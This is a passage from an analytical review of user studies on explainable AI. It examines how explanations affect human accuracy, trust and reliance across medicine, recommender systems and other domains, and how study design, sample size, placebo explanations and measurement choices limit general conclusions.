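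This agrees with the idea that an explanation helps more when people have more left to learn. But the interviews record only what clinicians think they need. When the researchers showed them two methods that gave different reasons for the same alert, the discrepancy did not worry them much as long as the alert was accurate. If clinicians judge the reasons by the alert's accuracy, they will struggle to use the reasons to judge whether the next alert is accurate.

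### Recommender systems and a business decision

Recommender systems, unlike diagnostic software, often deal with questions that have no right answer. A diner who ignores a recommended restaurant has not made an error in the sense the formula requires, so researchers tend to measure satisfaction, perceived fairness or understanding.

*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues, 2025) measured understanding in 271 participants. They saw how five imaginary friends had rated ten restaurants, and which restaurant a system recommended to the group. The system used one of three rules: choose the restaurant with the highest total rating, the highest minimum rating, or the most ratings above three. Participants got no explanation, a sentence about the rule, or the sentence with a chart. They then predicted the system's choices, worked out what would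 change them, and looked for mistakes.

| Test | No explanation | Sentence | Sentence and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a recommendation | 73% | 81% | 74% |
| Finding a change that would alter it | 52% | 54% | 53% |
| Detecting a wrong recommendation | 82% | 91% | 84% |

Neither kind of explanation significantly improved overall understanding (p = 0.23), but the rule the system used did affect it (p = 0.018). People understood the system better when it avoided choosing a restaurant that was very bad for anyone than when it counted ratings above three.

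The researchers suggest that people had already learned enough from the ratings and earlier recommendations. Everyone had seen the full table of ratings and practised on six examples, so an explanation had little to add, or little "complementary value" in Guo and colleagues' terms. A commercial recommender draws on thousands of other customers' purchases that its users can't see, so an explanation could add more to what they know. The sentence may have helped a little, since it had the highest score on all three tests, but the study was too small to establish this.

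*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) studied a business decision, asking 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's advice and could then change their answer. About half also saw a feature attribution. The model was 98% accurate, but the researchers altered its inputs so that its advice in the experiment was right only half the time.

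On average, participants switched from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times and from a right answer to a wrong one about once, so the advice made them slightly worse. We would expect this when people do better than chance and their adviser does not, because the adviser will usually be wrong when they disagree.

Matschak and colleagues argue that explanations have two opposing effects. People who found the AI more transparent were less likely to follow its wrong advice, when the researchers controlled for their other attitudes. But those people also tended to see the AI as more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with following more wrong advice. Overall, people who found the AI more transparent switched slightly more in both directions.

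The theory is reasonable, but the experiment gives it only weak support and is poor evidence that explanations harm business decisions. The researchers randomly assigned explanations, not perceptions of transparency. People who are inclined to trust software may rate it as transparent, competent and responsible, and also follow it when it is wrong. The explanations had almost no correlation with helpful switches (0.04) and only a weak one with harmful switches (0.11), which chance could easily produce in a sample of this size.

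### Is the domain itself the cause?

The studies differ in too many ways besides domain to support the conclusion that explanations tend to help doctors, make no difference to diners and mislead car buyers.

| | Brain tumours | Restaurants | Used cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 35 neurosurgeons and trainees | 271 people recruited online | 200 people recruited online |
| Explanation | Heat map | Sentence, with or without a chart | Chart of feature attributions |
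| AI's accuracy | 88% | Not applicable, since the rule defines the right answer | 50% |
| Main outcome | Accuracy | Understanding | Switches between right and wrong answers |

Any of the factors in these rows could explain a difference in results. The AI's accuracy is an especially likely one, because an explanation that makes people more compliant will appear to help when the model is 88% accurate, but will be useless or harmful when it is right half the time. If researchers had tested the car-price model at its original 98% accuracy, greater compliance would probably have improved people's decisions.

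Results also vary too much within domains for the domain alone to predict them well. Studies of prostate MRI found both good and bad results, as did studies of X-ray and other imaging tools in working hospitals. The nuclear simulator studies found benefits for one kind of automation and harm for another among people in the same profession.

Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) compared two domains more directly. They showed 166 people a video of a technician performing an ultrasound scan for a blood clot, and combined the results with those of 157 people in an earlier study of academic advising. In both studies, the human expert either made mistakes or did not. The expert worked without AI, asked an AI for help, or had an AI check the work automatically. Participants rated the expert on eight measures, including trustworthiness and expertise.

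Mistakes lowered all eight ratings, and the size of the drop did not differ significantly between medicine and advising. The effect of how the expert used AI differed significantly between the two domains on only one rating, how expert the person seemed. In medicine, people considered the technician more expert when the AI checked automatically (5.7 out of 7) than when the technician asked for help (5.0) or had no AI (4.6). In advising, all three arrangements scored between 5.7 and 5.9.

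This is some evidence that people's reactions to an expert's mistakes carry over from one domain to another, but it does not tell designers much about explanations, because Kim and colleagues varied how the expert used AI, not the explanations. Participants watched an expert instead of making decisions themselves, and in the medical study the AI was always right, so overreliance could not do any harm. The researchers also did not randomly assign people to domains. The advising study used an interactive program and the medical study used a video, and this difference in format could hide a real difference between domains or create a false one.

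Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of a significant difference does not show that the domains are equivalent. With about 80 people for each combination of domain and performance, the study had a good chance of detecting a difference between domains in the effect of mistakes only if that difference was at least roughly 0.6 standard deviations. Haag estimates the whole effect of explanations on performance at 0.09, so the study could have missed a difference between domains several times larger than that.

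To isolate the effect of domain, researchers could give all participants the same table of numbers, predictions and explanations, but tell half of them that the cases are patients and the other half that the cases are borrowers. If the explanations helped one group more, the difference would be due to the subject matter. The experiment would still leave out much of what makes real domains different, including professional training, legal liability and the chance to examine the patient. Researchers could add these one at a time, starting with those a designer can change.

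## Why do different users respond differently?

Some of the apparent differences between domains may be differences between users, since neurosurgeons graded the tumours and online volunteers priced the used cars. One large experiment compared members of the public with primary care physicians, keeping the subject and the kinds of AI support the same.

### The same aids for lay people and physicians

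Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, showed people photographs of skin conditions along with an AI model's diagnosis. They randomly assigned each participant to one of four aids:

- *Prediction alone*: the diagnosis and the model's confidence in it.
- *Heat map*: an overlay on the photograph, like the one on the neurosurgeons' scans.
- *Similar images*: three other photographs with the diagnosis that the model had predicted.
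- *Written explanation*: a few bullet points of reasons for the diagnosis.

The first model made the diagnosis, and GPT-4V, a language model that can read images, wrote the reasons for it. The researchers gave GPT-4V the diagnosis and asked for a justification, even when the diagnosis was wrong. They also told it to list only criteria it was certain of, so it had little opportunity to express doubt.

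The 623 members of the public judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The researchers selected the photographs so that the AI was right on ten of them. Overall, accuracy rose from 69.7% without the AI to 75.8% with it. The table gives the change for each aid in percentage points.

| Aid | All photographs | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
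| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The more an aid helped when the AI was right, the more it hurt when the AI was wrong. We would expect this if the aids mainly made people more compliant. The gap between right and wrong cases was significantly larger with written explanations than with the prediction alone (p = 0.032). The 2.9-point overall advantage of written explanations could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

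One photograph suggests why the written explanations were persuasive. It showed an unusual but harmless mole that the AI had classified as melanoma. GPT-4V wrote that the mole's two halves did not match, which is a standard warning sign and was at least partly true of this mole. Someone who had learned the warning signs a few minutes earlier would have struggled to see what was wrong with that reason.

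The 153 physicians had the much harder task of naming up to three diagnoses for each photograph without a list of options. The AI was correct about 79% of the time. The physicians' first diagnosis was correct for only 11.5% of the photographs without the AI and about 33% with it. The prediction alone raised their accuracy by 25.8 percentage points, heat maps by 21.6, similar images by 21.0 and written explanations by 17.7. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy barely changed with any of the aids.

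In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to the AI's errors. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department, describes expertise as a "firewall". The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because physicians who are right about one photograph in nine have almost no accuracy to lose. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have followed bad advice without changing their score. To show resilience, the researchers would have to count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong answers.

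A comparison between the physicians and 320 medical students who did the same task has a related problem. Xu and colleagues call participants "deferential" if they were never right when the AI was wrong. By this measure, physicians were 6.7 points less likely than students to be deferential (p = 0.037). But a photograph could show any of dozens of conditions, so someone could ignore the AI completely and still be wrong. The measure therefore can't distinguish deference from lack of knowledge, and physicians probably know more than students.

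The same definition affects a finding about the public. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (MIT News), Zewe reports that the most deferential users were also the worst at the task without AI. Deferential members of the public were right on 65.8% of photographs before they saw the AI's answers, compared with 72.5% for everyone else. However, people avoided being classed as deferential only if they correctly judged at least one of the two photographs that the AI got wrong. One photograph out of 12 is worth 8.3 percentage points, so the definition could have produced much of the 6.7-point gap.

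How much physicians resist the AI may also depend on when they see its answer. Some participants saw it before giving their own answer, and others only afterwards. Among physicians with written explanations, seeing the AI's answer first increased the share who were deferential by 19 percentage points. Each of the eight combinations of aid and order had only about 19 physicians, so this is a difference of roughly four people. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy in either group.

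### Three ways expertise could matter

Experts may know enough to check the AI's reasons and may be more willing to override it, and they are usually more accurate to begin with. The lead author, Xuhai "Orson" Xu, quoted by Columbia DBMI, argues that an expert can compare an explanation with what they already know, while for a less experienced user the explanation may become part of the evidence.

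These mechanisms can have very different effects. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time on a task with two possible answers, and its errors are unrelated to the user's. The table shows the results for four imaginary users who differ in how often they switch to the AI's answer when they disagree with it.

| User | Accuracy alone | Switches when the AI is right | Switches when the AI is wrong | Accuracy with the AI |
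|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 60% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Expert who reacts like the novice | 90% | 50% | 50% | 85% |
| Expert who usually overrides | 90% | 10% | 10% | 89% |
| Expert who can check the advice | 90% | 50% | 10% | 92.2% |

The first two users treat the AI the same way, but the novice gains ten points and the expert loses five. This is because the novice is usually wrong when disagreeing with the AI, while the expert is usually right. An expert who overrides the AI more often avoids most of that loss but cannot gain. Among the experts, only the one who can tell good advice from bad does better with the AI's help.

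An experiment that compares only final accuracy can't distinguish these mechanisms. If novices gain more from an AI than experts do, they may trust it more, or they may have had more room to improve. If experts gain nothing, they may have ignored the AI, or they may have followed it and made as many new errors as they corrected.

This may be why studies of expertise disagree. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians. AI support improved performance by a similar amount for experts and non-experts in nine studies, more for non-experts in six, and more for experts in two. The studies also defined expertise differently, so a hospital doctor could count as an expert when compared with a medical student and as a non-expert when compared with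 a subspecialist.

The evidence on trust is a little more consistent. In four of the five studies that measured attitudes, experts found AI less helpful or trusted it less. But of the ten studies that measured behaviour, five found that experts followed AI advice less often and five found no clear relationship. Two studies found that experts were less likely to follow advice that was wrong.

Jackson and colleagues argue that experts' lower trust is roughly appropriate, because clinicians who are already good at a task have less to gain from the AI. That fits the second and third rows of the table. This claim is about averages, though, and the reviewers add that individual clinicians often could not tell which recommendations to trust.

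Most of this evidence concerns AI support as a whole, and very few of the reviewed studies compared what experts and non-experts gained from explanations. In one study, explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI was uncertain, as expected if experts can check the AI's reasons. In another study, experts who found the explanations useful performed worse, which suggests that expertise does not reliably protect people from being misled by a convincing explanation.

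### Attention, thinking style and personality

People with the same training can also differ in how much information they can handle. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) tested this with a task like the one in which students chose unmanned vehicles on a program's advice. The display showed no additional information about the advice, a medium amount or a lot. The researchers also measured participants' attention control, roughly the ability to focus on what matters and ignore distractions.

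Transparency helped participants with higher attention control use the advice more accurately, but did not help those with lower attention control. This supports the idea that a display containing useful information can fail because some people cannot take it in while doing the task. Heavy workload might have a similar effect on anyone, which would fit the poor results of the army aviators who had four tasks to do at once. However, researchers can't assign people different levels of attention control, so the cause could be something that goes with it, such as general reasoning ability.

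Another possible influence is cognitive style, a person's usual way of thinking through problems. Xu and colleagues gave the physicians and medical students three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. One asked when a patch of mould that doubles in size every day, and covers a loaf of bread after 40 days, covered half the loaf. The quick answer is 20 days, but the right one is 39. With each additional point on this test, the share of deferential participants was about four percentage points lower (p < 0.001). This fits the idea that reflective people examine advice more carefully, but people who are good at puzzles may also be better at diagnosis, and the measure of deference is the same flawed one as before.

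Research on recommender systems has looked at a wider range of characteristics, but often for a different purpose. *Whom do Explanations Serve?* (Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues, 2024) surveys 124 papers containing 158 user studies. It also describes earlier experiments on personality, including one in which Sofia and colleagues used several persuasive techniques to promote songs by new artists. People with different personalities responded differently, and they were not very good at judging which technique would persuade them most. If that is also true of explanations in general, it is another reason not to rely on users' stated preferences.

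Alslaity and Tran compared persuasive explanations for films and for online shopping. For most of the personality profiles they studied, people with the same profile responded differently in the two domains. A rule such as "show extroverts what is popular" might therefore work in a film app but fail in an online shop. All of these experiments measured persuasion, which is not always in the user's interest. Fatahi and colleagues, for example, tailored explanations to interest people in films they had not wanted to watch.

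The 158 studies in the main survey provide limited evidence about who benefits from explanations. Wardatzky and colleagues found that participants often did not represent the people who use recommender systems in the domain being studied. Many researchers recruit through crowdsourcing sites, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk tend to be younger and better paid than the average person in their country. Only 114 of the studies recorded participants' ages, so nobody can check whether explanations worked differently for older people in the other 44. The studies also measured effects too differently for the reviewers to combine them in a meta-analysis.

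### Culture

The case for cultural differences starts with how people explain each other's behaviour. Suppose a man robs a bank. One observer may say he is greedy, another that he had lost his job and could not feed his family. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) reports that psychologists have repeatedly found that people in individualist cultures, such as the United States, prefer the first kind of explanation, which refers to something inside the person. People in more collectivist cultures, including India, Korea, Saudi Arabia and China, tend to prefer the second, which refers to circumstances, roles or social norms.

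Peters and Carman argue that many AI explanations resemble internal explanations. For example, the learning app Wiski told students that it "thinks" their level matches an exercise. An external explanation would be that the exercise had suited most other students at that level. If people judge software as they judge each other, users in collectivist cultures may find Wiski's wording less satisfying and trustworthy.

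That last step is uncertain, and Peters and Carman say they know of no study that has tested it. People may not think of a program as having a mind, in which case their habits in explaining human behaviour would not carry over. Some explanations are also hard to classify. Peters and Carman count feature attributions as internal because they describe how a model reached its output. But if a lending program shows that low income was the main reason for a refusal, the applicant could easily see that as an explanation in terms of economic circumstances.

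In psychology experiments, East Asian participants preferred more detailed explanations than Western participants did, and were more likely to group objects by overall similarity. They might therefore find an explanation that shows similar cases more useful than one that gives a short rule. Researchers could easily test this by showing both kinds of explanation to people in several countries and measuring both their accuracy and their satisfaction.

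Existing studies can't settle this question because most of them tested too narrow a range of people. Peters and Carman reviewed 206 user studies of AI explanations published between 2012 and 2022. Most sampled only Western populations, did not mention that culture might affect the results, and drew conclusions about people in general. People from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries make up about 12% of the world's population. Peters and Carman also examined more than 30 literature reviews of such studies, and most did not mention the problem either.

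This sampling leaves a gap in the evidence, but the results may still hold for other people. A heat map that fails to help Canadian neurosurgeons may fail for the same reasons in Korea. Peters and Carman also warn against treating countries as uniform, since people within a country vary greatly. A designer who gave every user in India an "external" explanation would be relying on a stereotype and an untested theory.

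### Do different users need different designs?

Xu and colleagues conclude that a one-size-fits-all approach to medical explanations is "not only suboptimal but potentially hazardous", but differences in how users respond are not enough to establish this. Suppose written reasons raise novices' accuracy by ten points and experts' by two, while a chart raises both groups' accuracy by one. Written reasons are the better choice for both groups, even though they help novices much more. If the chart instead raised experts' accuracy by four points, it would be the better choice for experts, and there would be a case for two versions.

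The usual statistical test for an interaction cannot distinguish these situations, because it checks whether the advantage of one design over another differs between groups, which is true in both examples. Designers need evidence that the first design is better for one group *and* the second is better for the other, each by enough to justify building and maintaining an extra version.

The dermatology experiment comes close to providing this. Compared with the prediction alone, written explanations were 2.9 points better for the public and 8.1 points worse for physicians, but neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.10 and about 0.2). The two effects differ by 11 points, with a range of −2 to 24 by a rough calculation from the published intervals, so it is uncertain whether the groups differ at all. The groups also did different tasks, so written explanations might help anyone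 choose between two answers and hinder anyone who has to come up with a diagnosis.

The ranking also depends on how the researchers score the physicians. Zewe reports that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone, which is true if only their first diagnosis counts. If a correct answer among their three diagnoses is enough, heat maps produced the largest gain, 48.8 points against 45.0 for the prediction alone. Written explanations came last on both measures, but with them, physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely than it did without AI (p = 0.018).

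For the public, the best aid depends on which errors matter most. Written explanations produced the highest average accuracy, but Xu and colleagues suggest giving lay people less persuasive aids, such as similar images. If the AI got 500 of 600 photographs right, then on the study's estimates, written explanations would lead to 24 more correct answers than the prediction alone on those 500 and about six or seven fewer on the other 100. The safer aid is therefore preferable only if each extra error does nearly four times as much harm as each extra correct answer does good.

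Across all four aids, AI support improved people's recognition of harmless moles by 11 points but of melanoma by only half a point. Most of the benefit was therefore fewer false alarms, and a missed melanoma may be far worse than several false alarms. To decide, a designer would need to know how many of the additional errors were missed cancers, but the published comparison of the aids does not report those separately.

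The other user characteristics provide even less reason for separate designs.

| Characteristic | What researchers have shown | Does the best design change? |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical expertise | Experts often trust AI less, with mixed effects on performance | Possibly, but the evidence is weak |
| Attention control | Transparency helped only people with higher attention control | No sign that it does |
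| Personality | Different techniques persuade different people | Perhaps, if the aim is persuasion |
| Culture | People explain human behaviour differently | Untested for AI explanations |

In the vehicle experiment, the additional information did not improve accuracy for people with lower attention control, but there is no report that it reduced their accuracy. A designer could reasonably give everyone the fuller display, unless it slowed some people down or tired them. Offering both displays would make sense if a simpler one helped people with lower attention control.

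Even then, the designer would need a way to tell who should get which version. This is easy when the groups use different products, such as a diagnostic tool sold to clinics and a phone app for the public. It is much harder when users differ in attention control, because an employer would have to test for it, and it may matter less on a quiet day than on a busy one.

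## Which features of the studies prevent general conclusions?

Studies often fail to show which design suits which users because researchers tested too few people or people unlike the intended users. Other weaknesses also make it hard to generalise from this research.

### Who takes part

Few researchers explain how they chose the number of participants. In *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman examined 220 papers with user studies of AI explanations, and 88.2% gave no justification for their sample size. Peters and Carman accepted a rule of thumb, a comparison with earlier studies or a remark about the budget as a justification, as well as a statistical calculation of the number needed. Yet 68.2% of the papers generalised their results beyond the population that the researchers had set out to study.

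This second figure depends on how Peters and Carman coded the papers. They counted a paper as "generalised" if its abstract, results, discussion or conclusion made at least one claim about people or users in general, or described a result as if it held across contexts and times. One example is "Explanations lead people to view errors as being 'less incorrect'", which they narrowed to say that explanations "led participants" to view errors this way. In another example, they changed only the tense, from what users "prefer" to what users "preferred".

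This coding arguably measures writing style in part. Scientists often use the present tense for what their results suggest, and one broad sentence was enough for a paper to count as "generalised", however many careful ones it also contained. Peters and Carman reply that researchers revise their papers many times, so they probably stand by any broad claim that remains. Two independent raters coded a quarter of the papers and mostly agreed with Peters and Carman's coding. This agreement shows that the criteria are clear, but not that every "generalised" paper claimed more than its evidence supported. The true share of papers that overgeneralise is probably below 68.2%.

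If researchers matched their claims to their evidence, papers with broader claims should have larger samples. Peters and Carman found no significant link between breadth of claims and sample size among the 126 quantitative papers (p = 0.061), but a weak link seems more likely than none. Their figures imply that a paper with broad claims had a larger sample than one without them about 62% of the time, and the link became significant when they excluded papers that had not been peer-reviewed (p = 0.027).

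A larger sample makes an estimate more precise but doesn't make the participants more like a product's users. Of 152 studies aimed at lay people, 107 gave no sign that the researchers had asked about participants' technical background, which earlier studies had found to affect responses to explanations. A "lay" sample from an online panel could be mostly Western and include many programmers.

Medical researchers more often test suitable people, but very few of them. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 user studies, which had 34.5 participants on average. About half of the purely quantitative studies had 16 or fewer. If researchers split 16 people into two equal groups, they have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least about 1.5 standard deviations. That is more than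 15 times Haag's estimate of how much explanations improve accuracy.

### What researchers vary

Suppose 2,000 people judge whether hotel reviews are fake, and half of them see a heat map of the words that influenced a model. The study would measure the heat map's effect precisely, but only for one task, one model and one interface. Someone designing loan software would have evidence from a single setting, despite the large number of participants.

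A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true effects across settings, *k* the number of settings in a study, and *N* the total number of participants, half of whom see the explanation. If researchers choose the settings at random, the typical error in estimating the average effect across all settings is

> √(τ²/k + 4/N)

Haag's figures implied that τ was about 0.22, which gives these errors:

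| Design | Participants | Typical error (SMD) |
|---|---|---|
| One setting | 100 | 0.30 |
| One setting | 2,000 | 0.22 |
| One setting | 20,000 | 0.22 |
| Twenty settings, 100 people in each | 2,000 | 0.07 |

Recruiting another 18,000 people for the same setting barely reduces the error, while spreading the original 2,000 over twenty settings cuts it by two-thirds. If τ is only 0.1, as it would be without Haag's five unusual results, the reduction from spreading them is smaller but still considerable, from 0.11 to 0.05.

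Most researchers study one setting. In the healthcare review, 72 of the 82 papers evaluated a system with a single AI model, and 55 used a single method of generating explanations. Only four compared explanation methods.

Some researchers try to make their results general by leaving out the details of real settings. *An Overview of the Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (XAI)* (2024) classifies 69% of the studies it covers as tests of explanation concepts and only 7% as research on a particular application. The concept studies mostly used fictional, simplified tasks, often so that the results would apply across domains. Simplifying gives researchers more control, but an artificial task is still a specific task, and it lacks the pressures of real work. For example, someone who approves imaginary loans in an online experiment has no deadline, manager or applicant to face.

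The psychologist Egon Brunswik argued in 1947 that sampling situations properly may matter more than sampling people properly, because people are probably "much more alike than are situations". But researchers who test explanations usually choose the situation themselves and recruit dozens or hundreds of people for it.

### Explanations with no content

The choice of comparison group also limits the conclusions. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested explanations of Bayesian optimisation, a method software uses to choose what to try next when searching for the best settings. The explanations used pictures, rules or ordinary language, and all three formats raised trust compared with no explanation. However, participants did not rate the system as more understandable or predictable. A comparison with no explanation cannot show whether trust rose because of the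 content of the explanations or whether any explanation would have raised it.

Psychologists have long known that a reason can persuade people even when it explains nothing. In an experiment by Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the researcher had only a few pages to copy, 60% of people agreed to a request without a reason, and 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone waiting for a copier.

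*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tried this with a mock nutrition app. Thirty people chose meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations. Another saw empty ones; for example, the app said it needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The third group learned that the app used her details to calculate her calorie and nutritional needs, and saw the level of certainty for its recommendations.

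| Out of ten people in each group | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The middle column shows that the content of the real explanations accounts for at most one of the eight additional people who trusted the app. Without that column, the real explanations would seem to have persuaded all eight.

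The experiment is too small to show that real and empty explanations are equally effective. Even the difference between no salads and four could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.09). All the participants also had a background in IT. The "empty" explanations were not quite empty, because one included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result. Three people in that group mentioned this promise, although they still rejected the salad. The promise may have raised trust more than simply being given a reason did.

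Other studies suggest that the placebo effect is far from universal. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge, with advice from an AI, whether songs had been winners or losers in the Eurovision Song Contest. People followed the AI less often when it gave plausible but bogus explanations than when it gave none. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes an experiment in which empty explanations raised trust only if people thought a human had written them. An earlier study by the same team found that people learning chess puzzles did significantly better on tests after explanations they could act on than after empty ones. The content of an explanation probably matters more when people have to learn something than when they only rate their trust.

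A poor explanation can also lower people's opinion of a system. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), adding either faithful or random explanations lowered people's stated trust in the best classifier, which was 97% accurate. So if researchers compare a new explanation only with a nonsensical one, the new one may look good because the nonsensical one made the system seem worse. They need three groups, one given no explanation, one given an empty explanation and one given a real one.

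A placebo effect could also raise performance, which may partly explain why random highlighting helped people to spot fake reviews. FCAI's *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance* reports an experiment in which people did better at a task simply because they expected an AI to help. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, concludes that many studies "may have been skewed in favor of AI systems". Comparing AI support with and without explanations removes much of this problem, since both groups expect help, but some of it remains if the version with explanations looks more advanced.

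### What researchers measure

Researchers can use the same word for different outcomes. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues classified what each healthcare study measured, regardless of the term its authors used.

| Outcome | What different studies measured |
|---|---|
| Understanding | Whether people could interpret the explanation; whether they knew how the model behaved; whether they felt they understood |
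| Trust | Answers to rating scales; remarks in interviews; changes in stated trust over a series of cases |
| Performance | Decisions compared with the right answer, using the prediction and explanation together |
| Reliance | Willingness to hand over a decision; how often people changed their answers |

Differences within a row can reverse a conclusion. In one study, most of the medical experts found the charts easy to interpret and could pick out the most influential inputs, but still did not understand how the model worked. A researcher who asked only about the charts would have reported a success. Thirty-three of the 82 studies measured understanding, and 17 of them relied only on self-reports, although people tend to overestimate how well they understand. Only two used questionnaires that tested how people thought the system worked.

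Most of the researchers wrote their own questionnaires, and almost none reused questions from an earlier study. If one team finds that explanations raise trust by half a point and another finds no change, the difference may come from the quality of the explanations or from what the questions measure.

### What a pooled correlation means

Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, with a confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. They call the correlation "moderate" in the abstract and "weak" in the results. "Weak" is the better word, since a correlation of this size means that explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. The results also varied considerably between studies (I² = 78%). Their estimate of this variation gives a rough prediction interval from 0.01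 to 0.37, so the correlation should be positive almost everywhere but negligible in some settings.

It is less clear what was correlated with trust. In an experiment, researchers give explanations to some people and not others, so a correlation with trust reflects the effect of the explanations. If all 90 studies were experiments like this, the correlation of 0.196 would correspond to a standardised mean difference of about 0.4, more than four times Haag's estimate for accuracy. In a survey, people rate how explainable a product is and how much they trust it. Satisfied customers may rate both highly, even if explanations had no influence on their trust. Atf and Lewis required studies to report statistics such as correlation coefficients and the reliability of questionnaires, which suggests that many of the 90 were surveys. Their conclusion that explainability "does indeed bolster trust" needs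 evidence from experiments.

Differences between instruments distort the figure further. Random error in two questionnaires weakens the correlation between them:

> observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not random error. Suppose the true correlation between explanations and trust is 0.3 in every setting. Two good questionnaires with reliabilities of 0.9 would give an observed correlation of 0.27, while two crude ones with reliabilities of 0.5 would give 0.15. Reviewers would find heterogeneity even though the true relationship was the same everywhere.

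Overlapping questions, by contrast, exaggerate the relationship between explainability and trust. The trust questionnaire in the Bayesian optimisation study includes questions about how understandable and predictable the system is. If other researchers correlate scores from such a questionnaire with ratings of explainability, some of the correlation arises because the two measures overlap. Atf and Lewis's average comes from an unknown mixture of studies that understate the relationship and studies that exaggerate it. The average is decent evidence that ratings of explainability and trust tend to go together, but a poor guide to how much an explanation would change a particular user's trust.

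### When more trust is no gain

Even a reliable estimate of trust would not show whether a design was good. Atf and Lewis distinguish trust, a person's belief, from trustworthiness, a property of the system, and point out that people can come to trust an unreliable system.

| | Trust when the system is right | Trust when it is wrong | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
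| Explanation A | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Explanation B | 3.5 | 2.0 | 3.2 |

Explanation A produces higher average trust than explanation B, but only B helps people tell good answers from bad ones. If a study reported only average trust, designers who want fewer errors would choose the wrong design.

In *Trust Me on This* (2026), people compared pairs of AI-generated responses, one of which was objectively better, and did not always trust the better one more. However, in the study with faithful and random explanations, neither kind raised people's trust in a classifier that was right only 3% of the time. A system that is usually right is probably the greater danger, because its users have few chances to discover that a wrong answer can come with a reassuring explanation.

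### How counting studies misleads

Reviewers who cannot pool such varied results often count each study as a vote for or against explanations instead. The table shows the results they could expect from 20 experiments if the true effect were the same in every setting.

| True effect (SMD) | People per group | Significant benefits | Positive results, significant or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 50 | 6 | 19 |
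| 0.09 | 50 | 1 | 13 |
| 0.09 | 1,000 | 10 | 20 |

In the first row, explanations helped equally in all 20 studies, but a reviewer who counts significant results would report that they failed in 14. Pooling the studies would give an estimated effect of about 0.30, with an interval from 0.21 to 0.39. More studies of the same size would not improve the count, because about two-thirds of them would still find nothing significant.

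The last row scores best on both counts because its experiments are large, even though its effect is less than a third of the first row's. A tally such as the one in the medical-imaging review therefore reflects the size of the studies as well as the value of the explanations.

Counts of favourable studies can also exaggerate how well explanations work. If researchers measure seven unrelated outcomes and a reviewer counts a study as favourable when any of them improves significantly, about one study in six would qualify by chance even if the explanation had no effect. Healthcare studies that combined interviews with questionnaires measured almost seven properties on average.

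Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues' map of how properties such as trust and confidence relate to each other has a similar weakness, because for quantitative studies they recorded a relationship only if a study found a significant correlation. A relationship confirmed by the only study that tested it therefore looks the same as one confirmed by just one of ten studies. The map is useful for choosing what to measure, but it does not show which relationships are reliable.

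Studies that seem to disagree are sometimes about different questions. For example, three of the healthcare studies appear to conflict on whether experience affects performance. Senior doctors did better than junior ones in one study, and there was no significant difference in another. In the third, experienced people gained most when the system added explanations to its predictions, while the least experienced got worse. This third result is about who benefits from explanations, and a doctor can perform better than a colleague without benefiting more.

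Meta-analysts avoid the worst of these errors by estimating the size of each effect, and they can check whether studies with a high risk of bias change the result. They still depend on how the original researchers designed their experiments. Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature*, argue that each experiment is one point in a large space of possible experiments, and that researchers rarely record where their point lies. If only ten features of a setting mattered and each had two values, there would be 1,024 kinds of setting. Haag's 68 comparisons could cover at most 68 of them, and many probably use similar settings because researchers reuse popular tasks.

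### Better reporting, comparison groups and measures

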